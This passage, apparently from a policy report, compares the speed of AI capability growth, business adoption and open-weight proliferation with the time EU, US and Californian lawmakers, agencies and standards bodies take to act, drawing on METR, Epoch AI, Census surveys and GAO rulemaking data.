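METR tracks a more intuitive quantity, the time people need to complete the tasks that a model can do at a given success rate. METR originally estimated that this task length doubled every 7 months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons* summarises an update that added newer models, in which the doubling time for recent models was about 3.5 months, or more than tenfold growth a year.

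A reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete tasks. Doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. The task lengths were much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could make them 2.3 times too high or too low. A regulator could therefore trust the trend more than a claim that a particular model handles, say, eight-hour tasks. Capabilities are also becoming harder to measure, according to METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

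Some of the acceleration may have been a one-time gain. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* argues that developers were rapidly raising the compute they used for reinforcement learning towards the amount used for pretraining. Once the two are equal, this source of extra growth runs out. The long-term trend would then return to its earlier slope, less than a year ahead of where it would otherwise have been.

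### AI's contribution to AI research

A lasting acceleration is more likely if AI speeds up the research. The most detailed evidence on this comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic between August and October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test results, compute, staffing and AI use.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that this conclusion rests on a measured 1.9-fold speed-up on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4.

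METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up but thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. Readers can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster.

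The sharpest alternative explanation comes from the blogger nostalgebraist, in a comment on METR's findings in the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). The comment points out that the 2024 acceleration was an acceleration at OpenAI. Anthropic's pace of progress didn't change then, but it roughly doubled in late 2025. If each company doubled its pace once, Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI, and AI need not have done much of the research.

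*dprkay's Shortform* (2026) found that the same METR data fit well if Anthropic's scores jumped when it introduced Mythos, a larger family of models, and then rose 1.63 times as steeply as before. A jump from a larger model may not happen again, but a steeper slope would keep shortening the time before any threshold becomes outdated.

Google DeepMind, meanwhile, reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its progress. Both reports can be right, because companies adopt new methods at different times and may use AI differently in their research. The difference between them makes it risky to write one company's growth rate into a rule for the whole industry.

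Outside assessment also takes time. METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November, nearly four months after the mid-July date it covered. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models at that date was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

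### Steady rates and sudden jumps

Four months can matter a great deal if progress comes in jumps, but they matter little if it is slow and even. An average rate does not show when the next jump will come.

If training methods improve by a steady threefold a year, a compute threshold with a tenfold margin lasts 2.1 years. If the same progress instead arrives as one 27-fold jump every three years, the threshold could last anywhere from almost no time to three years, depending on how soon after it is set the next jump comes. At an annual review, the threshold would be at most threefold out of date under steady progress, but could be 27-fold out of date after a jump.

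Forecasts based on OpenAI's loss record vary widely with the period used to estimate the slope. Pachocki expects another set of new capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, according to The Rupture Brief. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the slope before February 2026, one year at the average since GPT-3.5, and less than five months at the recent slope. Until early 2026, a planner would have had three years of data supporting the slowest estimate.

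Better monitoring would help, but it can't remove the delay. In simulations with realistic noise, Ho and colleagues' method took two to three months to detect a sudden doubling in the pace of progress. It also raised false alarms in 38 per cent of simulations in which nothing had changed, so a regulator who tightened the rules at every signal would often do so for no reason. Waiting for more data has a drawback too, because at the 2026 slope OpenAI's loss falls as far in three months as it used to fall in 21.

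## Surveys and usage records of how AI spreads

A better model affects few people outside the company that built it until the company releases it (deployment). Firms and individuals then adopt it at their own pace (diffusion), while other developers learn to build something as good (proliferation). These processes move at very different speeds, and people arguing about whether the law has time to respond often quote figures for one as if they described another.

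### Intervals between releases

In *The Release Clock*, Segreto counted the flagship models that seven developers have released since March 2023. They released eight in the rest of that year, an average of 38 days apart, and 23 in the first half of 2026, an average of eight days apart. The eight-day average covers releases from all seven companies combined, and each company released a flagship about every eight weeks on average.

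OpenAI has released models at a similar pace, according to release dates from Epoch AI. After GPT-5 in August 2025, it released five successors by late April 2026, one every 52 days. Anthropic's Opus models came 82 days apart over a similar period. Google has been less regular. According to Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026), it released small, fast models roughly once a month last summer, but the flagship it had promised for June had still not appeared in September. When Google released Gemini 4 Neon in November, the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) said the pace of its releases was still accelerating.

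Release intervals are a poor measure of progress, because companies now release smaller improvements more often. GPT-5's five successors together added about 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the first, GPT-5.1, scored no higher than GPT-5. A law requiring a full safety review of every release would have led to five reviews in under nine months, including at least one for a model with no measurable gain.

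Such a law could also start too late. American companies tend to take months to release a finished model, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, and a duty that begins at release doesn't cover the period when only a company's own staff use the model.

### What business surveys count

The US Census Bureau sends a survey to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 17 to 20 per cent of firms said they used AI (US Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026). By early October the share was 24.6 per cent (table in Kent Applied, *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*).

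The long-run trend is harder to read because the Bureau has changed its question twice. Until November 2025 it asked whether a business had used AI in "producing goods or services" in the last two weeks. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, reports that the share answering yes rose by 3.9 points, or 68 per cent, in the year to September 2025, which puts it at just under 10 per cent. The Bureau then asked about AI use in "any of its business functions", and the first survey with that wording gave 17.3 per cent. The new wording apparently added about as many points as growth in adoption did over the next eleven months.

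*The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) describes the second change, in which an executive order led the Bureau to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)" from 19 October 2026. The new wording seems to have made little difference, as the share went from 24.6 to 24.2 per cent, and then to 25.0.

European rates are higher in some countries and much lower in others. Eurostat, the EU's statistics agency, found that 20 per cent of firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5 per cent a year earlier, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. The range ran from 5.2 per cent in Romania to 42 per cent in Denmark. National figures for 2026 show further rises:

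- Finland reached 55 per cent, up 17 points, according to Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026).
- Germany reached 37 per cent, up 11 points, according to Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026).
- Latvia reached 18.5 per cent, up 6.3 points, according to Centrālā statistikas pārvalde's *Uzņēmumos pieaug mākslīgā intelekta izmantošana* (2026).

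The gap between Germany and the United States may be due more to the American question, which covers just two weeks, than to the smallest firms, which only the American survey includes. In Willison's breakdown by size, US firms with 10 to 49 employees use AI at about the same rate as those with one to four.

Among US businesses that use Ramp to handle their spending, 55.9 per cent paid for AI in September 2026, according to *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026). *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (FRED Blog, 2026) describes this as more than half of all US businesses, but the data cover only Ramp's customers. *AI adoption in 2026* also cites a McKinsey survey in which nearly nine in ten respondents reported regular use somewhere in their organisation. More than a third of those respondents worked for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue.

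### Workers, hours and chat logs

Since 2024, the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have asked a representative sample of working-age Americans whether they use generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) for their job. FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* shows that the share who do rose from 33.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2024 to 45.2 per cent in the second quarter of 2026.

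The same survey also measures how much workers use AI, and these figures are far smaller. FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that AI assisted with 6.3 per cent of all working hours in the second quarter of 2026, up from 4.1 per cent. By workers' own guesses, it saved 2.2 per cent of all working hours.

| US measure | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI in the last two weeks | early October 2026 | 24.6% |
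| The same survey, weighted by employment | winter 2025–26 | 32% |
| Ramp customers paying for AI | September 2026 | 55.9% |
| Executives' survey, weighted by employment | November 2025 | 78% |
| Workers using generative AI for their job | second quarter of 2026 | 45.2% |
| Workers who did so in the past week | second quarter of 2026 | 39.2% |
| Workers who did so every day | November 2025 | 12% |
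| Working hours with AI assistance | second quarter of 2026 | 6.3% |

Allen attributes most of the disagreement between surveys to whom they sample and whether they count firms or people. Large firms use AI more and employ most workers, so a count of firms gives a lower figure than one weighted by employment. This surely explains part of the disagreement, but when *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, weighted the Bureau's responses by employment, the rate rose only from 18 to 32 per cent. Executives surveyed that same winter gave answers that implied 78 per cent, so most of the gap must have some other source.

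Allen suggests several possible reasons why survey estimates differ. People who answer the Census survey may think that only substantial use counts, and about a tenth say they don't know. Executives may feel pressure to report that their company uses AI. Small changes in a question's scope also matter. Telecompaper's *Over 4 in 10 European companies using AI* reports that 42 per cent of smaller European firms in a Eurobarometer survey said they used AI "or algorithmic management".

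Chat logs don't rely on people remembering how they used AI. For its first Economic Index, in February 2025, Anthropic sorted millions of conversations with Claude by job task and found that software development and writing made up nearly half. But logs cover one company's service and count conversations rather than people, so a few heavy users can outweigh many occasional ones. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) add in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* that classifiers tend to assign too many chats to generic activities that many occupations share.

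The measure in the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) suggests that AI use has spread across most occupations but less far within them. In more than 80 per cent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but at least half do so in only 40 per cent.

AI's effects on businesses have also been modest so far. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69 per cent of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years.

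The spread of AI among firms has become fairly predictable, at least in the short run. In late 2025, just over 20 per cent of US firms expected to be using AI within six months, and in the second quarter of 2026 just over 21 per cent were using it, according to a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper that TechInformed describes. In 2023, firms had expected about twice as much growth in AI use as actually occurred.

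### Two centuries of adoption lags

Economists also have a much longer record of how other technologies spread. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied how long 15 technologies, from steamships to the internet, took to reach each of 166 countries after being invented. Their data cover about two centuries.

Historical records often don't show when a country first used a technology, so "An Exploration of Technology Diffusion" infers the date from the shape of the growth curve. In the paper's model, use climbs steeply soon after a technology arrives, then levels off as each further improvement adds less. If use in a country is still climbing steeply, the technology probably arrived recently. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. The lag varied widely and was shorter for newer technologies.

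Those 45 years are a bad forecast for AI, because Comin and Hobijn measured when a technology arrives, and anyone with an internet connection in most countries could use ChatGPT soon after its launch in November 2022. Steamships and railways needed ports, track and a lot of capital, while people can use a chatbot on phones they already own. Countries still differ in how far use has spread since then, as the eightfold gap between Denmark and Romania shows.

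### How soon others can run a frontier model

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can download, alter and run it. The developer can't then monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. The time open models take to match closed ones is therefore a rough guide to how long a company's safeguards can keep a capability from becoming widely available.

For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and looked for the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months. It rises to six months if the open model must have a strictly higher estimated score than the model it is catching up with. An earlier analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found a gap of three months.

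Other tests give broadly similar results. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses a different general index. For hacking ability, the UK's AI Security Institute published its first comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in mid-2026. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports an estimate by Lyptus Research. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* has a more recent figure.

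| Test | How far open-weight models trail |
|---|---|
| General ability, Epoch AI's index | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| General ability, Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 months |
| Short hacking tasks, AISI | 4–5 months |
| Simulated network attacks, AISI | almost 7 months for the best open model |
| Hacking tasks, Lyptus Research | 5.7 months |
| Hacking ability, Epoch AI's index, October 2026 | 6–7 months |

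AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in hacking ability through most of 2025. Epoch AI's October figure comes from a different test, so it is hard to say whether the gap is still closing.

These estimates probably make open models look closer to the leading models than they are. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers concentrate on the public ones. The leading companies also don't release all their best models. Interconnects points out that Chinese developers can keep improving their models during the months that American companies spend on testing before release. If the American companies released models as soon as they finished them, the measured gap would be wider.

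The gap is also a measure of past progress. AISI found in mid-2026 that the open model GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four to seven months earlier. Two newer closed models had just made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had ever recorded, and AISI says its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat them. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for hacking at its release but found it significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

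Many of these models need far more hardware than most people own. Smaller models that fit on a consumer graphics card take longer to catch up, but Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) puts their delay at a year or less on four measures of performance. Once they do, a government can't rely on cloud companies to refuse service, because users can run the models on their own computers.

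### Whether slow diffusion gives institutions time

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for patience in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI to electricity and the internet. They distinguish the invention of better models from the development of products that use them and the diffusion of those products. They argue that AI's large effects on the economy and society come with diffusion, so rapid progress in models need not bring equally rapid change. The executives' reports of little effect after three years fit this argument well.

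They then argue that AI spreads slowly because organisations take time to change. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors, since owners had to redesign buildings and reorganise production around them. Safety requirements slow adoption further in medicine and other fields where mistakes are dangerous.

Consumers are a counterexample. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026) reports that by June 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT appeared, 57 per cent of US adults said that someone in their household had used AI in the past two months. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that counts of users don't show how little most of them use the tools. The figure of 6.3 per cent of working hours supports this, at least for work.

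Some evidence fits less well with the premise that AI spreads slowly. Epoch AI found that the share of new mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4 per cent in April 2026 to 25 per cent in August. Some of that rise could reflect greater openness about using AI, but it is far faster than any in the business surveys. Mathematicians can choose their own tools, whereas a hospital or a bank needs many people to agree. Slow diffusion seems to be specific to organisations and may not hold where individuals can decide for themselves.

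Slow diffusion plausibly gives institutions time to adapt to harms that grow with use, such as unfair hiring decisions or faulty medical advice, because courts and regulators can learn from early cases while the stakes are still fairly small. They have less time with consumer products. Slow diffusion doesn't help with harms that need only a few capable users.

Attackers don't have to wait for a quarter of businesses to adopt AI before using it to exploit software. Developers of open-source software often publish the code for a fix before users receive the update. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working one-click attacks on six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

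Defenders often have to wait for organisations to change. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos, a critic of open release, points out that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week but a hospital can't. In the Census survey, the share of US firms using AI has recently risen by about 8 percentage points a year. At that pace, only another 3 to 5 per cent of firms would start using AI for anything during a gap of four to seven months. Slow diffusion therefore makes the security problem worse, even though it gives labour regulators time.

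Polls by Epoch AI and Ipsos in June and September 2026 found no detectable increase in the share of US adults who had experienced a cyber incident. This is somewhat reassuring, but three months is a short period, and a poll of individuals would miss most attacks on companies.

On misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments will struggle to stop capable models from spreading and should strengthen defences instead, for example by improving the email filters that catch fraudulent messages. The short gap between closed and open-weight models supports their claim about spread. If an open model matches a closed one within half a year, restricting access to the closed one delays the spread of its capabilities by about half a year. That delay can still be useful if defenders get access early and use the time to repair their systems. AISI similarly describes the gap as preparation time.

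### Which rules should follow which speed

Workplace rules, liability law and most sector rules should be timed to how fast AI spreads. The number of people these rules affect depends on how many organisations use AI and for what, and courts and regulators need real cases to work from. If the share of US firms using AI keeps rising by about 8 percentage points a year, it will take around three years to go from 25 to 50 per cent, so a review every two or three years would probably keep up. Some sectors will need a review sooner, such as publishing and information technology in Finland, where 96 per cent of firms already use AI.

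Legislators could tie a review to AI adoption, but they would have to choose the statistic carefully. A clause set to take effect when 15 per cent of US firms used AI would have been triggered in November 2025, when the Census Bureau changed its question. Hours of use would be a better trigger than the share of firms that use AI at all.

Rules on misuse and security should be timed to how fast AI abilities spread, which means planning in months. Preparation should start when a closed model first shows a dangerous ability, because the time to prepare has run out once an open model has it. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks is enough for some extra testing, but few organisations could replace vulnerable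 systems in that time. The Next Web notes that the White House's voluntary reviews of models for cyber risk reportedly don't cover open models.

Many organisations will need both kinds of rule. A health regulator can revise its requirements for diagnostic AI every few years as hospitals adopt it. But if it revises its deadlines for fixing software flaws just as slowly, attackers will have had the means to exploit those flaws for years before it updates them.

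## Legislative and agency records of how long law takes

A review every two or three years, or a security rule revised within months, is possible only if the institution in charge can move that fast. Legislatures and agencies publish dated records of their work, so researchers can measure their speed. The results depend heavily on which starting date researchers use and which laws they include in the sample.

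### Average times in the European Union

Most EU laws go through the ordinary legislative procedure. The Commission proposes a text, and it becomes law once the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, agree on the same version. They have up to three rounds, called readings, to agree. Usually they negotiate in meetings with the Commission, known as trilogues, and settle the text at first reading.

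The European Parliament's *Developments and trends in the ordinary legislative procedure* covers the 415 laws completed between July 2019 and July 2024. They took 20 months on average from proposal to signature. During Brexit, the pandemic and the war in Ukraine, Parliament passed some laws under an urgent procedure. These took 1.7 months on average and the rest took 24, which implies that roughly one law in six was urgent. Largely because of the urgent procedure, 118 of the 415 laws needed no trilogue, compared with 28 of 401 in the previous term, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Adoption of OLP acts* (2025).

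EU figures allow a rough check of Marchant and colleagues' argument that legislatures have become slower. AK Europa, the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, gives averages for 2004–2009 of 15 months for laws that needed one reading, 31 for two and 44 for three. Weighted by the share of laws that finished at each stage, the average is about 20 months. The same calculation for 2014–2019 also gives about 20. Parliament hardly ever used the urgent procedure in those years, so we should compare them with the 24 months that laws passed without it took after 2019, which is about a fifth longer. Part of the increase comes from budget programmes whose negotiations were interrupted by the 2019 election.

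These averages are probably too optimistic as forecasts for a new proposal. Slower laws finish later, so the average rises as a term goes on. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2024) put the first-reading average at 15 months with six months of the term left, but its later count put it at 17. The averages also exclude proposals that never pass. The Commission withdrew 43 proposals during the term, and a 2016 proposal on coordinating social security systems remained unfinished after the Council had rejected two provisional deals.

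### The AI Act, 2021 to 2024

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, took almost 38 months from proposal to signature. It passed at first reading, and non-urgent laws passed at that stage took an average of 20 months.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act |
| 6 December 2022 | The Council agrees its position |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament agrees its position |
| 9 December 2023 | Negotiators reach a political deal |
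| 13 March 2024 | Parliament approves the text |
| 21 May 2024 | The Council approves the text |
| 13 June 2024 | Parliament and the Council sign the Act |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models start to apply |

The original proposal sorted AI systems by their intended use, such as screening job applicants, and put the heaviest duties on high-risk uses. This didn't suit general-purpose models, which have no single intended use. The Council began to mention such systems in its drafts in late 2021. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, six days before the Council agreed its position, which left most of the detail on general-purpose AI to a later measure. Parliament then wrote specific duties for the developers of these models. France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules in November 2023, but the final Act has a separate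 chapter on general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most powerful.

If the Act had moved at the average pace of a first-reading law, Parliament and the Council would have signed it around 21 December 2022, three weeks after ChatGPT appeared. It would probably have contained no real duties for the companies building such models. The slower procedure produced a law that fit the technology better, although nobody planned this.

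The delay also left developers of general-purpose models without duties under the Act until 32 months after ChatGPT's release, and the EU has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems. If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, it rises almost 200-fold in the 39 months between the Act's proposal and its entry into force, so a compute threshold in the 2021 draft would have needed a very large margin.

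### How long US agencies take

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, timed 16 major or otherwise significant rules that four regulators issued between January 2006 and May 2008. According to GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), they took just over four years on average. Individual rules took anywhere from under a year to nearly 14 years. GAO's dates for each rule also show how long agencies worked before and after publishing a proposal:

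| Regulator (four rules each) | Years before proposal | Years from proposal to final rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities and Exchange Commission | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Department of Transportation | 1.5 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | 4.0 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| Food and Drug Administration | 4.4 | 2.6 | 7.0 |
| All 16 rules (rounded) | 2.6 | 1.6 | 4.3 |

Two very slow rules from the Food and Drug Administration, on dietary supplements and prescription drug labelling, raise the average. Without them it would be 3.2 years. GAO chose the rules at random within these agencies but warns that they don't represent all rulemaking. The start dates are the agencies' own best estimates, and staff had sometimes worked on an issue for years before the official start.

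GAO attributes the differences in how long rules take partly to the complexity of the subject, changes in management's priorities and the amount of review. White House review seems to account for little of the total time, though it is often blamed for delays. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) looked at five years between 2002 and 2012 and found that formal review took 3 to 9 per cent of the time needed for economically significant rules.

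### The dispute over ossification

Many American legal scholars think that procedure has made rulemaking far too slow, a condition they call ossification. McGarity (1992) made the classic case in *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process*, arguing that added procedures, required analyses and outside reviews were burdening rulemaking, and that agencies were starting to look for ways to avoid it. McGarity and others mostly blame the courts. Since the early 1970s, judges have taken what they call a "hard look" at agencies' reasoning and struck down rules they found poorly justified. An agency that expects a lawsuit therefore has to assemble a huge record to defend its rule.

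Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, tested this claim statistically. They collected the rules that the Department of the Interior proposed for public comment between 1950 and 1990 and measured the time from each published proposal to the final rule. McGarity had dated the problem to the second half of the 1970s, so they compared rules proposed before 1976 with later ones.

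The later rules were slower. The department finished about 80 per cent of the earlier rules within 200 days, but only 40 per cent of the later ones. Within a year, it had finished about 90 per cent of the earlier rules and 65 per cent of the later ones. Even in the later period, it finished about 90 per cent within two years. McGarity had suggested that an average rule might now take five years, but only 17 rules in the whole dataset, less than 1 per cent, took that long.

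The department turned about the same share of its proposals into final rules in both periods, 89 per cent in the first and 88 per cent in the second. Some of the extra time may have been well spent, since agencies began to explain their rules properly. The average final rule from the National Park Service, including its explanation, grew from 849 words to 4,014.

*Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (Yackee and Yackee, 2010) covered all federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006 and also found that most could act fairly quickly. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) reports a separate analysis by O'Connell in which nine of ten agencies averaged less than two years.

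Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, replied that Yackee and Yackee had misunderstood the claim. Most of the 2,718 rules in their Interior study were routine, and Pierce agrees that agencies can issue routine rules quickly. The concern is about the hundred or so rules each year that are controversial and have large economic effects. Pierce also thought that the study started timing rules too late. Wendy Wagner and colleagues had found that EPA spent an average of four years on each of 90 rules before proposing it and only a year and a half afterwards. GAO's four EPA rules show the same split.

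GAO's data help show how much each objection matters. Measured from the proposal, as in the Interior study, GAO's 16 rules took an average of 1.6 years rather than 4.3. Most of the apparent disagreement therefore comes from the different starting points. The type of rule also seems to matter, because agencies finished only 10 of GAO's 16 rules within two years of proposing them, compared with 90 per cent of Interior's later rules. With so few rules, though, the size of that difference is uncertain.

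Pierce goes too far in applying the EPA's ratio to the Interior rules and concluding that most of them probably took six to eight years in total. A minor change to a national park's rules surely needs much less preparation than a limit on toxic air pollution, as Pierce's own distinction between routine and high-stakes rules implies. Pierce also concedes that nobody had timed a large sample of high-stakes rules from start to finish.

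Averages over thousands of rules can hide a few extreme delays. The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* reports that the median rule took about 13 months, while four rules from the federal workplace safety agency averaged a decade.

A rule on the most capable AI models would be controversial, and the companies it covered could afford to challenge it in court. GAO's four-year average is therefore a better starting point for planning than the Interior Department's one or two years, even though it comes from a small sample. Courts also reject final rules that the proposal did not adequately foreshadow, so the agency has to settle much of the content by the time it proposes the rule. In GAO's sample, the step from proposal to final text alone took 1.6 years on average, longer than the 1.4 years that a compute threshold with a tenfold margin would last at recent growth rates.

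Agencies rarely meet the deadlines Congress sets, as Pierce points out in the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*. Removing procedural steps might not speed up rulemaking as much as reformers hope, because some delays are deliberate. Potter (2017) argues in *Slow-Rolling, Fast-Tracking, and the Pace of Bureaucratic Decisions in Rulemaking* that agencies rush to complete rules when the politics are favourable and hold them back when they are not.

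### Orders, accords, state laws and stalled proposals

Governments have other ways to act, and some are far quicker than a major statute or agency rule.

| Measure | Clock starts | Outcome | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order 14110 | Signing, 30 October 2023 | In force immediately | None after signing |
| White House accord | Signing, 29 September 2026 | First deadline, 31 December 2026 | 3 months |
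| California's SB 53 | Introduction, 7 January 2025 | In force, 1 January 2026 | 12 months |
| EU AI Act | Proposal, 21 April 2021 | In force, 1 August 2024 | 39 months |
| EU ePrivacy Regulation | Proposal, 10 January 2017 | Withdrawal announced, 11 February 2025 | 8 years, with no law |

The starting points are not comparable, because a bill's introduction is public but officials draft an executive order or negotiate an accord largely in private. The first two rows therefore leave out an unknown amount of preparation.

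President Biden's executive order 14110, which needed no vote in Congress, gave federal agencies dozens of tasks, many due within a year, and required developers of very large models to report to the government. It lasted just under 15 months, until President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule in September 2024 to make the reporting regular but hadn't finished it when the order was revoked. The testing centre now called CAISI, which the department announced in the same week as the order, continued to operate after the revocation.

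The White House accord is a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, four months after the signing, which is much faster than any rule in GAO's sample. But the companies must hire their auditors a month before the standards are due, and neither deadline had arrived when Reuters reported them in early December.

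SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and includes a compute threshold and a review clause. California's governor signed it less than nine months after its introduction, but legislators had already spent most of 2024 on a stricter bill, SB 1047, which he vetoed. The state took almost 20 months from the introduction of SB 1047 in February 2024 to the signing of SB 53, about the same as the EU's overall average.

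The ePrivacy Regulation was supposed to replace a 2002 directive on the confidentiality of electronic communications and cover newer services such as WhatsApp. The Commission wanted it to apply from May 2018. Parliament was ready to negotiate by October 2017, but the national governments took until February 2021 to agree a common position, and the talks that followed never produced a deal. In its 2025 work programme, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement and because the text was out of date. The 2002 directive stayed in force.

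### Speed and durability

How easily a government can undo a rule depends largely on who must agree to the change. One president can revoke another's executive order with a signature. A company can leave a voluntary accord, though its reputation may suffer. Undoing SB 53 would take a new state law, a court ruling against it or a federal law that overrides it. Changing the AI Act requires another agreement between Parliament and the Council.

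EU law builds a similar trade-off into its emergency powers. The treaties allow the Council to adopt certain economic measures in a crisis without Parliament's agreement, but these measures must be targeted and temporary. The Commission proposed 14 such measures between 2020 and 2023, compared with five between 2010 and 2020. The urgent procedure has no such restriction, so a parliament can pass a lasting law within weeks if enough of its members agree it is necessary.

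SB 53 also suggests that the trade-off between speed and durability is weak, since it became law fairly quickly and is much harder to undo than an executive order. A long procedure doesn't guarantee a durable law either, as the ePrivacy proposal shows. These cases are too few to establish how much durability a government typically loses by acting a year sooner.

How long a rule stays in force is also different from how long it stays useful. Executive order 14110 ended because the presidency changed hands, whether or not its provisions still fitted the technology. The 2002 ePrivacy directive has survived because lawmakers couldn't agree on a replacement. A governance time horizon for an executive order should therefore account for the date of the next election as well as the growth rate of compute.

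### What experts expect

Expert surveys give a much more pessimistic picture than the average durations do. For *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) ran a policy Delphi, a survey in several rounds designed to bring out disagreements as well as consensus. In April 2024 they invited 203 specialists in European AI policy, and 29 took part in at least one of the two rounds. In the first round, 81 per cent of the 22 respondents thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years, and none thought it unlikely.

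That result reflects what a small group believed in mid-2024, and a legislature can't use it to estimate how long its next bill will take. The question didn't define "keeping up", so two respondents could agree while one imagined a delay of six months and the other a delay of six years. Most of those invited did not reply, and only two of the first-round respondents came from industry. The forecast runs to 2034, so nobody can check it yet. One participant rejected its premise, arguing that technology-neutral laws such as the EU's data protection regulation don't have to follow every innovation.

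In the second round, Ojanen and colleagues asked what would keep the AI Act workable as technology changes. Of the 18 who answered, 84 per cent rated enough resources for enforcement as important, and 78 per cent rated updating the Act through delegated and similar measures as important. Only 61 per cent rated a technology-neutral definition of AI as important. Enforcement and updating happen after a law is adopted. The usual statistics on speed don't cover that period, because the European Parliament measures time only up to signature and GAO only up to publication of the final rule.

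## Publication records of standards bodies

Before anyone can enforce a law on AI, someone must turn phrases such as "human oversight" into requirements that engineers can build to and inspectors can check. In the EU, standards bodies do much of this work by seeking agreement among the interested parties, which is harder to schedule than a vote in parliament.

### Stages and target times

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a federation of national standards bodies. Its members first vote on whether to start a project. A working group of experts then writes a draft, and the responsible committee revises it until the members broadly agree. Every national body can then comment and vote on the draft during the enquiry stage. The committee deals with the comments and holds a final vote if it needs one, and then ISO publishes the standard.

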